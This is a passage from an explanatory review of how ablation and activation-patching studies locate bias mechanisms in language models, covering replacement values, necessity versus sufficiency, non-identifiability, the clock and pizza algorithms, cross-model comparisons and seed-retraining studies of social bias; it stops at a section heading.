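# Single-model and multi-model ablation studies of bias: does a mechanism found in one language model hold in others?

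## What a bias mechanism is and what an ablation can show

A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. It is trained on very large collections of human writing, from which it learns associations along with grammar and facts. Some of those associations lead to bias, a systematic difference in the model's output tied to a feature that should not matter, such as a person's gender, race or dialect.

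A bias appears as a pattern in a model's outputs. Its mechanism is the causal route from input to biased output, meaning the information the model uses and the internal parts that carry it. Researchers usually look for the mechanism through ablation, which means removing something and checking whether the bias shrinks. Most ablation experiments use one model or a handful, but readers easily take the results to apply to language models in general. Whether this is justified depends on what counts as "the same mechanism" and on how much ablation can establish about even one model.

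### From prompt to next word

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector is the starting state of the residual stream, which *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes as the central highway of the network. Every part of the model reads from the stream and adds to it.

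The stream passes through a stack of layers, each with two kinds of part. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, so that in "The nurse said that" a head working at "that" can fetch something from "nurse" two words earlier. An MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron) then works on each position separately. Its neurons each respond to some pattern in the stream and write a vector back when the pattern is present. If x is the stream entering a layer and x′ the stream leaving it, then, leaving out some rescaling steps,

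x′ = x + attention(x) + MLP(x + attention(x)).

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score for each token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities.

Every part only adds to the stream, so a researcher can subtract or replace one part's contribution and let the rest of the computation run. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), Li and Subramani studied five small models, each with between 234 and 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons. A circuit is a small set of these parts that together are supposed to produce some behaviour. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so some researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to find directions in the stream that each match one recognisable concept.

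### Scoring a bias from paired prompts

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) works through an example with the prompt "The nurse said that". The model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14, where 1 would mean no preference. Changing "nurse" to "man" raises "he" to 31.5% and lowers "she" to 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect of the swap is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6, which measures how far the ratio for "nurse" is from the ratio for an explicitly male subject.

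Benchmarks apply the same idea to whole sentences. CrowS-Pairs, a widely used set, contains pairs such as "Old people can't learn new tricks" and "Young people can't learn new tricks". Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, score a model by the share of pairs in which the stereotyped sentence gets the higher log probability per byte of text. A score of 50% means no overall preference. They also compute the average difference in log probability between the two sentences, which reflects how strong the preferences are. The share doesn't, so a model that slightly prefers the stereotype in 60 of 100 pairs gets the same share as one that strongly prefers it in those 60.

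When a model makes recommendations, the simplest bias score is the gap between two groups' recommendation rates, in percentage points. If the model recommends 60 of 100 applicants who write in standard English and 52 of 100 who write the same thing in a dialect, the gap is 8 points. Scores like this describe only the model's outputs.

### Four levels at which two models can agree or differ

Two models agree on *output* if they show the same bias score on the same prompts. They agree on *information used* if the same property of the input causes the bias in both. A text in dialect gives clues about who the writer is, but it may also have shorter sentences or plainer vocabulary than its standard English version. One model may respond to the clues about the writer and another to the sentence length, even if their bias scores match.

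Agreement on *location* means that corresponding parts of the two networks carry the signal. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) points out that a head's position within its layer is arbitrary, so a given function need not be in the same numbered head, such as head 1 of layer 3, even in two models with the same design and training data. Researchers therefore have to compare location more loosely, by depth in the network or by what a head does. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) asks whether two teams that use the same architecture and data end up with the same attention heads.

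The last level is the *exact weights*, the numbers that training produced. Two networks can have different weights and still compute the same function. For example, reordering the heads within a layer, and moving each head's weights along with it, changes the weights' positions but not the function the network computes.

So "these models have different mechanisms" can mean four different things. One researcher can correctly report that two models differ because different heads matter, while another correctly reports that they agree because both respond to the writer's race. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) traces much of the confusion over whether networks learn the same things to comparisons that mix levels of abstraction. It uses the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the procedure it follows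 and the physical realisation of that procedure. However, *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that neural networks blur the line between procedure and realisation, and in a real model it will not always be possible to separate "which information" cleanly from "which parts".

Predicting a model's behaviour on new inputs depends mostly on knowing what information the model uses. Someone who knows that a model responds to inferred race can predict what happens when an applicant's name changes but the rest of the text does not. Knowing that the signal passes through layer 14 doesn't help with that prediction, but it is very useful to an engineer who wants to edit the model.

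### Kinds of ablation

Cue ablation removes or swaps a signal in the prompt, such as by changing "nurse" to "man". It needs no access to the model's internals, so it works on closed commercial systems. It directly tests which information the model uses, but isolating one signal is difficult because natural cues carry several at once. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) notes that a first name conveys both race and social class. Removing the name therefore removes both signals.

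In component ablation, the researcher switches off an attention head, a neuron or a feature while the model runs. This requires access to the weights and can help show where in the model a bias is computed. In data ablation, the researcher retrains the model without part of its training data, such as the text from Reddit. This investigates where a bias came from rather than how the finished model computes it, and each test requires a new training run.

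Activation patching, described by Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, copies internal values from one run of a model into another. A researcher chooses two prompts that differ in one respect, runs the model on the first, and saves its internal activations. The researcher then runs the model on the second, replacing the activations of one chosen part with the saved values, and measures how far the output moves towards what the first prompt produced. In the pronoun case, a researcher would save a head's activity during "The man said that", insert it into a run on "The nurse said that", and check whether "he" becomes more likely. Vig and colleagues call the resulting change the indirect effect through that head.

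Yahia and colleagues use a variant that takes three runs of the model on each sentence. The first run is on the intact sentence. In the second they add random noise to the word that names the group, and in the third they keep the noise but restore the original activity at a single place. Their measure is

(restored bias − corrupted bias) / (intact bias − corrupted bias),

which is 1 if restoring that place brings back the whole preference and 0 if it brings back none.

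### What to put in place of the missing part

An ablation has to replace a component's output with other values, because later layers still take input from it. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, mean ablation with the component's average output over a set of prompts, and resample ablation with its output on another prompt chosen at random.

The choice of replacement value affects what an ablation removes. Suppose a head outputs 11 after words associated with women, 9 after words associated with men, and 10 on average. Setting the output to 10 removes the gender information and little else. Setting it to 0 also removes the constant 10, which later layers may depend on for reasons unrelated to gender. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains more generally that zero ablation removes both a head's average output and its variation, while mean ablation removes only the variation. Resampling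 keeps the value realistic but can insert false information, as if the prompt had been about someone else.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the two kinds of damage deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried about the input, and spoofing is the disruption that the replacement value causes downstream. To keep spoofing low, they replace the component's output with the constant that harms the model's performance least. They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, using sentences in which the model must predict who received an object. For the median component, the damage under the best constant was 11.1% of the damage under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. Most of the importance measured by the usual methods was therefore spoofing.

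Conclusions can also change with the ablation method. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits did slightly better on the kind of input used to find them. This advantage was statistically significant in every model under resample ablation but in none under mean ablation. If one team zero-ablates one model and another team mean-ablates a different one, their results may differ because of the procedures rather than the models.

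There is a cruder problem. Removing any large chunk of a network makes it worse at everything, and a model that can no longer finish a sentence has no preference between "he" and "she" either. Li and Subramani handle this by also removing a random set of parts, of the same number and type, and counting only the excess damage:

necessity = (accuracy without the random parts − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model.

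Comparison with random sets doesn't show whether a circuit is specific to its task. Removing their circuits of heads and MLP blocks mostly did more damage than removing the random sets, but removing another task's circuit hurt nearly as much as removing the task's own. The difference was 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. A drop in bias after ablation therefore shows little unless the study also reports what else dropped.

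### Necessity and sufficiency

Ablation tests whether a part is necessary for a behaviour by checking whether the behaviour survives without it. Patching the part's original activity into a disrupted run tests whether the part is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching in the other direction, from the disrupted run into the intact one, is a form of resample ablation and tests necessity.

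Two toy circuits show why removing a component and restoring it are different tests, and why neither can replace the other. In an AND circuit, the output needs both A and B. Removing either one breaks the output, but when both are missing, restoring only one does nothing. In an OR circuit, either A or B is enough, so removing only one changes nothing, and when both are missing, restoring either one brings the output back.

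Real transformers contain OR circuits. When researchers ablate certain important heads, previously idle backup heads take over part of their function. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which backup heads restored about 70% of the lost effect, so the experimenter saw only about 30% of it. Ablating heads one at a time is a poor way to find these backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that on GPT-2 small this approach scored between 0.60 and 0.75 at identifying them, depending on the replacement value, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper's proposed method scored between 0.94 and 0.97.

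Patching and ablation can disagree even when no backup component becomes active. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves this for an idealised network in which several components each add to a score whose sign decides the answer. Let α₁ and α₂ be a component's activity on prompts 1 and 2, and let β be the strength with which that activity pushes the score. Patching the component from prompt 1 into prompt 2 shifts the score by β(α₁ − α₂), while ablating it on prompt 2 shifts the score by −βα₂. Because patching depends on the difference between the two activities and ablation depends only on α₂, the size of one shift does not limit the size of the other.

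For example, two components with β = 1 might each contribute −0.5 to the score on prompt 2 and +1 on prompt 1, so the score on prompt 2 is −1. Patching in either component's value from prompt 1 raises that score to +0.5 and flips the answer, so either component is sufficient to change it. Ablating either one instead raises the score only to −0.5, which leaves the answer unchanged, so neither component is necessary for it.

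Khemais also found the disagreement in a small trained transformer on an artificial recall task. Patching one site flipped the answer 85% of the time, but ablating the weights that feed the site still left 57% of answers correct. The theorem assumes that contributions add up, which is only roughly true of large models. Even so, one team could patch a model and name six heads as the source of its bias, while another could ablate the same model head by head and name none. A reader who thought the two papers studied different models would wrongly conclude that the mechanisms differ.

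Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, annotated 186 claims in 50 papers on model internals and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the method supported. A typical mistake is to write "*the* circuit" after showing that *a* circuit has an effect. They are also stricter about necessity than most experimenters, arguing that an average effect over a set of prompts does not show that a part was necessary on any particular prompt. Ablation therefore tests necessity only on average, over the prompts tested and with the chosen replacement value.

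### An invented example: two models with the same gap

The models and figures that follow are invented. Models A and B each read short letters from people applying to rent a flat and recommend some of the applicants. Each letter has a standard English version and a dialect version with the same content. Both models recommend 60% of applicants when the letters are in standard English and 52% when they are in dialect, a gap of 8 percentage points.

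Model A infers the writer's race from the dialect and marks the letter down because of race. Model B doesn't use race, but it gives higher marks to long, complex sentences, and the dialect versions happen to have simpler ones. Real models can also show dialect disparities without identifying the writer's race. In tests by Tonneau and colleagues, the open model OLMo-2 never identified a writer as Black from dialect, yet it showed the largest dialect disparities of their three models.

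| Intervention | Gap in A (points) | Gap in B (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8 |
| Cue ablation: remove wording that signals race, keep sentence complexity | 0 | 8 |
| Cue ablation: equalise sentence complexity, keep wording that signals race | 8 | 0 |
| Component ablation: mean-ablate the heads that carry inferred race | 0 | 8 |
| Component ablation: mean-ablate the heads that carry sentence complexity | 8 | 0 |

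B may well contain heads that encode inferred race. But a network can encode a property without using it for the task, and in that case removing the heads does not change the gap.

Suppose a team studies only A. Its prompt experiment and its component experiment agree, and it concludes that language models penalise dialect because they infer race. That is correct for A but leads to several wrong predictions about B. The team would expect removing racial markers from the letters to close the gap, but in B it does not. It would also expect a name common among Black Americans to lower the recommendation rate for a letter in standard English. In B the name has no effect, so an audit that relies on names would find no bias even though B marks down dialect letters. The team would expect B to treat a recent learner of English fairly if nothing in the letter signalled race, but B marks down the short,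 plain sentences that such a learner may write. Finally, it would expect a dialect speaker who writes long, elaborate sentences to be at a disadvantage, which is true in A but not in B.

A real model can use both kinds of information, so real results would be less clear-cut than the table. In a third model, either kind alone might be enough to produce the full 8-point gap. Ablating one would then leave the gap at 8 points, as in an OR circuit, and only ablating both would reveal that the model used either.

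## Theory and simple tasks: why equal outputs can have different causes

The hypothetical models A and B have the same 8-point gap, but different mechanisms produce it. How often real training yields such pairs depends on how tightly the training data constrain a network's internal mechanisms. Theory and experiments on small tasks both suggest that the constraint is fairly loose.

### What training leaves open

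Training adjusts a model's weights to lower its loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the training text. The loss depends only on the model's outputs, so two sets of weights that give the same predictions on that text have the same loss, even if they compute those predictions differently. Most training also includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which somewhat narrows the choice among such sets.

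A small calculation shows how this could produce A and B. Let r be 1 if a letter has wording that signals the writer's race and 0 otherwise, and let s be 1 if its sentences are simple. Suppose a model lowers an applicant's chance by

penalty = u·r + v·s

percentage points. If every training letter with r = 1 also has s = 1, and the reverse, then the penalty on a dialect letter is always u + v. Training data in which those letters do 8 points worse determine that u + v = 8, but leave u itself open. Model A is the solution with u = 8 and v = 0, model B has u = 0 and v = 8, and u = 3 with v = 5 fits just as well. The solutions differ only on letters where r and s come apart, and the training data contain none of those.

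In real text the two cues overlap only partly, so the data favour some splits over others. If that preference is weak, the random starting weights, the order of the training examples or the architecture can decide the outcome. Machine learning researchers call this underspecification, a term that Alexander D'Amour and colleagues popularised in a 2020 paper. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on test data similar to the training data but behave differently on other data.

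### One network, many explanations

Underspecification is about which network comes out of training. A separate problem is that several incompatible explanations of the same trained network may pass the usual tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call this non-identifiability in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. The term comes from statistics, where a quantity is identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it.

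Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained on XOR, a function of two inputs that outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. XOR can be computed in more than one way. For example, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A" give the same answers through different intermediate steps. The network is small enough to search exhaustively, and the team searched it from two opposite starting points.

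Starting from the parts, they ran every possible sub-network on its own and found 85 that reproduced XOR perfectly. For each of these, they looked for logic gates (such as AND and OR) that the neurons' activity could represent. They found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, about 45,500 in all. Starting from the algorithm, they took two candidate ways of computing XOR and looked for neurons that behaved like the intermediate steps. They tested each match by changing an intermediate value in the algorithm, making the matching change in the network, and checking that the two outputs still agreed. In total, 159 ways of matching steps to neurons passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

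As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from the parts, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from the algorithm. Training one network on several logic gates at once lowered the count, at least up to four gates. Language models learn far more tasks at once, so the counts from toy networks are a poor guide to them. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models may not have this problem, but argue that someone would have to show why. They found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s.

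Someone who only wants to predict or control one model may not mind that several explanations fit, since any that predicts correctly will do. Comparisons between models are less reliable, because two researchers could each take a different one of the 85 circuits from identical copies of the XOR network and report that the networks work differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* describes a dispute of roughly this kind, in which one team explained how networks combine permutations and a later team, working under identical training conditions, rejected that explanation for another.

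### Clock and pizza

Modular addition wraps around, as on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59 and found two main algorithms. Both begin by placing the numbers on a circle. If there are p numbers, the number a sits at (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p for some whole number k. On an ordinary clock, p is 12 and k is 1, so w is 30 degrees.

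The clock algorithm adds the two angles. This takes multiplication, because cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and a transformer can use attention to multiply. Each candidate answer c then gets the score

clock score = cos(w(a + b − c)),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct sum.

The pizza algorithm instead takes the midpoint between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line (or which pair of opposite pizza slices) the midpoint is on. MLP neurons can do this with absolute values and no multiplication. The score becomes

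pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It shrinks as the two numbers move apart on the circle and reaches zero when they are opposite. On a 12-hour clock, the correct answers score as follows.

| Numbers added | Correct answer | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
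| 1 and 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

The pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 have different sums, but each pair's midpoint is the centre, so a single pizza gives the same output for all three.

Trained networks compensate for this weakness by using several circles with different values of k, so that numbers nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another. (With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite.) When Zhong and colleagues restricted a pizza network to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely for particular differences between the two inputs. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, compared with 100% for a clock network with three circles. Both intact networks answered everything correctly, so their answers alone could not distinguish them, but the scores behind the answers revealed the algorithm. For each circle of the pizza network, the pizza formula accounted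 for about 99% of the variation in scores and the clock formula for about 75%.

The architecture largely determined which algorithm a network learned. Networks with standard attention learned the clock algorithm, while those with attention replaced by a constant learned the pizza algorithm. When the team varied the strength of attention between these settings, networks switched sharply between algorithms, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Some networks seemed to combine the two algorithms. Others used neither, and only 34% of the one-layer networks that solved the task had arranged the numbers in circles.

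Researchers dispute whether clock and pizza are two different mechanisms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* treats them as two versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each circle narrows the answer to numbers that lie near each other on that circle, and only the correct answer scores well on all the circles together. Assuming that every neuron follows a simple wave, the paper proves that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Clock networks, pizza networks and plain MLPs all followed that pattern. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) also argues that clock and pizza networks can be reconciled, because the output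 scores of networks trained on this task tend to share a geometric shape.

Both sides can be right, since they describe the networks at different levels. The shared algorithm is enough to explain how an intact network gets its answer, but predicting which sums fail after damage requires knowing whether the network uses the clock or the pizza version.

### Five axes for comparing language models

Nobody can write formulas like these for everything a language model does, so comparisons between language models need looser standards. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, by the cognitive scientist Sean Trott, proposes five axes along which a mechanism might correspond across models.

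| Axis | Two models correspond if the relevant parts... |
|---|---|
| Functional | do the same job, wherever they are |
| Developmental | appear at a similar point in training |
| Positional | sit at a similar depth, absolute or relative |
| Relational | connect to other parts in similar ways |
| Configurational | occupy similar regions or shapes in the space of weights or activations |

In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott considers only the functional axis strictly necessary. An example Trott gives of functional agreement is that knocking out each circuit changes its model's behaviour in similar ways. This standard is too loose for bias. Ablating the race heads in model A closes that model's gap, and so does ablating the sentence-complexity heads in model B, so the two sets would count as functionally alike unless the definition of their function included the information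 they carry.

Trott tested the developmental and positional axes on Pythia, a family of open models with public copies saved throughout training. He looked for "1-back heads", which attend from each token to the one just before it, in four model sizes, with nine training runs per size that differed only in their random seed. In all four sizes, the heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. Their growth curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between runs of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and more strongly.

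Although these heads are very simple components and formed at a consistent point in training, their location was less predictable. In the smallest model, they tended to form in either layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the run, even though the runs shared the same design and data. Trott identified the heads by their attention patterns and did not test what they contributed to predictions.

*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* retrained transformers of several sizes from different starting weights and compared their attention heads layer by layer. Heads in the middle layers were the least stable, and heads diverged more in deeper models. In the deeper layers, unstable heads mattered more to the model's performance than stable heads in the same layer. Weight decay made heads considerably more stable, as one would expect if it narrows the range of solutions, and the residual stream varied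 less than the heads did. A list of important heads therefore carries over poorly even to a retrained copy of the same model. Bias scores can also change with the random seed.

### Comparisons across model families

Models from different developers differ in far more than the seed. In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) compared six such models on questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?", which every model answered correctly at least 98% of the time. They swapped the two numbers to turn a "yes" question into a "no" question, then patched each head's activity from the "yes" run into the "no" run. A score of 1 would mean one head fully restored the "yes" answer. They also looked for the first layer at which the two kinds of question formed separate clusters in the residual stream.

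| Model | Best head | Second | Third | "Yes" and "no" separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.17 | just after the best head's layer |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.07 | just after |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.16 | just after |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.12 | just after |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.07 | two layers before |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | seven layers before, partially |

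Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the Qwen models share a circuit in which one or two heads write the answer into the stream, while in Llama and Gemma the work starts earlier and involves many heads. The scores support this for Gemma but not for Llama, whose best head scores 2.6 times as much as the runner-up, compared with 1.7 times in Qwen2.5-7B. The evidence for Llama is mainly the clusters, which come from a plot of only the two largest directions of variation. That plot could miss a signal in a smaller direction in Qwen's earlier layers. The Llama and Gemma models are also the only two listed as instruction-tuned, so model family may not be the only relevant difference.

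*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) covered more tasks. The models were Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each token passes through only a few of the many MLP blocks. Xu grouped heads by what they attend to, mean-ablated each group, and compared the damage with the effect of ablating ten random sets of heads in the same layers. One of the four tasks was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". All three models gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on at least 99.6% of prompts. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of prompts on which the right name was the model's top prediction.

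| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Heads attending to the right name | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Heads attending to the repeated name | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |

In the first row, the same intervention nearly destroys the ability in one model and improves it in the other two. The second row shows why attention patterns are weak evidence of what a head does. Of the three models, Pythia has the head that attends most sharply to the right name, yet removing such heads made it slightly better at the task. On a different task, matching people to cities, removing the heads that seemed most relevant in Pythia raised its accuracy from 49% to 86%.

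The choice of measure also affected the results. Removing OLMoE's repeated-name heads cut the right name's average raw-score lead over the wrong one from 3.95 to 0.95. It barely changed the model's top answers, though, so counting only correct answers would have made those heads seem irrelevant.

Xu's results don't fully support the main claim that no two of the twelve combinations of task and model shared the same main group of heads at a comparable effect size. Previous-token heads were the main group in five of the twelve. On the people-and-cities task, they were the main group in both OLMo and OLMoE. Removing them lowered accuracy by 32 points from 79 in OLMo and by 38 points from 91 in OLMoE, a loss of about 41% in each case. The table also shows that the repeated-name heads mattered equally in Pythia and OLMo. The study is good evidence that one model's most important heads may not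 matter in another, but the same groups of heads also recur fairly often.

### The case for universality

Chris Olah and colleagues put forward the opposing view, the universality hypothesis, in 2020. It holds that similar features and circuits recur across networks. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability* quotes their view that researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features if the hypothesis is true in its strongest form, but would have to study a few important models one at a time if it is mostly false.

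The best-supported example is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and helps the model predict the token that followed it. Researchers have found induction heads in models of many sizes, where they emerge at similar stages of training, sit at similar relative depths and work with the same kind of partner head. These findings cover four of Trott's five axes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* lists further cases from earlier work. Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters solve the Mary-and-John task with a stable algorithm, even though the individual heads involved change during training. "Successor heads", which help a model step from Monday to Tuesday, recur across model families. Gemma 2B handles subject–verb agreement in English and Spanish with similar circuits.

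Trott suggests that induction heads recur because they closely fit what models are trained to do. Text is full of repeated sequences, and copying from an earlier occurrence is an obvious way to predict them. By that reasoning, models should differ more in how they perform tasks that several methods handle equally well. Successor heads may be an intermediate case. The classic kind attends to the current item in the list, but Xu's best candidate in Pythia 1B gave 91% of its attention to the previous token and 7% to the current one.

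A broader version of the hypothesis, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, predicts that models represent the world more similarly as they grow. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested this on 16 models from eight families with 800 reasoning problems. Their score is 1 when two models arrange the same inputs in the same pattern of similarities and 0 when the patterns are unrelated. They split each network at the first layer where a simple classifier could predict better than chance whether the model would get the problem right. The average score between models was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it, so the models were far more alike in how they took in a problem than in how they produced an answer.

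Even the first figure is hard to interpret. In a separate comparison, untrained models with random weights scored 0.864 against each other, while trained models scored 0.612. High similarity can evidently come from the architecture and inputs alone, so it is weak evidence that two models have learned the same mechanism.

### What a structural difference proves

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested whether circuits with different parts in the same model also work differently. The task was to copy from earlier in a sequence, such as predicting "D" after "A B C D … A B C". The team sorted words into four bands by how common they were in the training data and added a mixed condition. They searched for a circuit three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

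The circuits for rare words were larger, and each band had connections of its own, which made the circuits look specialised. But those connections also helped on the other bands, and in every model except the smallest, a core shared by most bands achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within one band also produced different circuits. The likely explanation is that the network has redundant routes and the search procedure selects only some of them, so small changes in the input change which ones it selects.

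This negative result might only mean that the tests were not sensitive enough. To check, the team trained small transformers on a task with two rules, copying from the prompt and recalling a memorised answer. Direct ablation confirmed that six of these models used different parts for the two rules, and the same tests detected a difference in function in those models. The main experiment could still have missed effects smaller than about 1 to 3 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the model.

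Circuits within one model can also differ in function. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote several versions of four standard tasks, for example with two people or three, and found a separate circuit for each version in three models. They then tested whether each circuit worked on the other versions of its task. Of 136 pairs of circuits, 43 worked in both directions, meaning each circuit worked on the other's version, 86 worked in only one direction, and 7 worked in neither. The circuits' structure hardly predicted these results. The median overlap in connections was 0.54 for pairs that worked in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that worked in one, and 0.45 for pairs that worked in neither.

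Before attributing a difference in circuits to the models, a study should check how much circuits vary within one model when the task is reworded. It also should not assume that a circuit that performs well is a single mechanism. When Rai and colleagues mixed arithmetic problems with questions about which object was in which box, the search returned one circuit that did well on both, but almost all of its connections came from the separate circuits for the two tasks.

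These studies could answer the question because they could run one circuit on another's inputs. There is no direct equivalent between models, since a set of Llama's heads cannot run inside Qwen. Researchers have to compare the effects of interventions instead. That is why Xu's first row, where removing the same kind of head in the same way had opposite effects, is better evidence than a list of head numbers. If two studies of pronoun bias only name different heads, they may have found different routes through very similar computations.

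Matching ablation results are also inconclusive. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, examined heads in a Qwen model that matter for adding and subtracting times. Ablating a set of five damaged this ability far more than others. The activity of such heads indicated whether the prompt asked for addition or subtraction, and restoring the leading head at the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Yet moving that head's activity from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt did not make the model add. It raised the log probability of the addition answer by 1.21, but activity from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.34. The head seems to have carried general context rather than an instruction to add. Heads in two models could therefore both pass the ablation test but have different functions.

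These simple tasks also cannot show how often biased models rely on different cues. A model that reliably completes the Mary-and-John sentence has to use the fact that John's name appears twice, because nothing else in the prompt gives the answer. Xu's three models must therefore use the same information, even though different heads carry it. Number comparison and modular addition also require every model to use the same information. A dialect gap, by contrast, can come from any of several cues. The simple tasks are still good evidence that location and procedure vary between models that give the same answers.

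## Retraining experiments: seeds, data and post-training

Two models from different developers usually differ in architecture, training text, random seed and post-training all at once, so a difference in their bias has no single obvious cause. Researchers can isolate a cause by retraining the same model with only one of these factors changed. Any difference beyond chance must then come from that factor. Retraining is expensive, and almost all the evidence on pre-training comes from models of about a billion parameters or fewer.

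Yahia and colleagues apply the method to social bias. They scored more than 780 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), including models trained with ten different seeds and on 25 different mixtures of data. Most of the checkpoints come from the same few runs, and there are closer to 40 separate pre-training runs.

### Changing only the random seed

The seed sets a model's starting weights and the order of its training examples. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained 25 copies of BERT, an early Google language model, that differed only in their seeds. They distinguish a single trained model, which they call an artifact, from the procedure that produced it. Most papers on BERT had tested only one artifact, so their findings might not hold for other models trained by the same procedure.

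Their main example was gender bias in working out whom a pronoun refers to. They trained small classifiers on top of each BERT and tested them on sentences about 60 occupations. The bias score was the correlation between the classifier's gender leaning for each occupation and US employment statistics. Accuracy hardly varied between seeds (62.6% ± 1.2 points), but the bias correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. A study of a single copy could therefore have found very little occupational stereotyping or a lot, depending on the seed.

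van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, did the same for Pythia, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Models of the same size had similar accuracy on science questions but often gave different answers. Their agreement settled at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores on gender-bias benchmarks also varied widely, which van der Wal and colleagues put down to unreliable benchmarks rather than real differences in bias.

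Yahia and colleagues' results for the ten 410-million-parameter models make it possible to check this. The overall CrowS-Pairs score had a standard deviation of only 1.21 percentage points across seeds, but the score for physical appearance ran from 45.83% to 65.28%, a span of 19.44 points. That category has 72 sentence pairs, so the span amounts to 14 pairs. Suppose each model's preference on each pair were an independent random draw, with a 57% chance of favouring the stereotype (the average across seeds). The standard deviation would then be

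√(0.57 × 0.43 / 72) ≈ 5.8 points,

and the observed figure is 5.9. So the spread is no evidence that some seeds produce a general prejudice about appearance and others don't. For gender, which has 320 pairs, the same calculation gives 2.8 points and the observed figure is 1.3. The seeds agree about gender more than independent draws would.

Much of the spread in overall scores comes from two bad runs. Van der Wal and colleagues had identified seeds 3 and 4 as outliers, with sudden spikes in training loss and poor accuracy on ordinary tasks. These two models have the lowest CrowS-Pairs scores, 50.09% and 48.84%, so they look almost unbiased, but they are also the worst language models of the ten. Leaving them out cuts the range from 3.9 points to 2.0.

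### How early the bias appears

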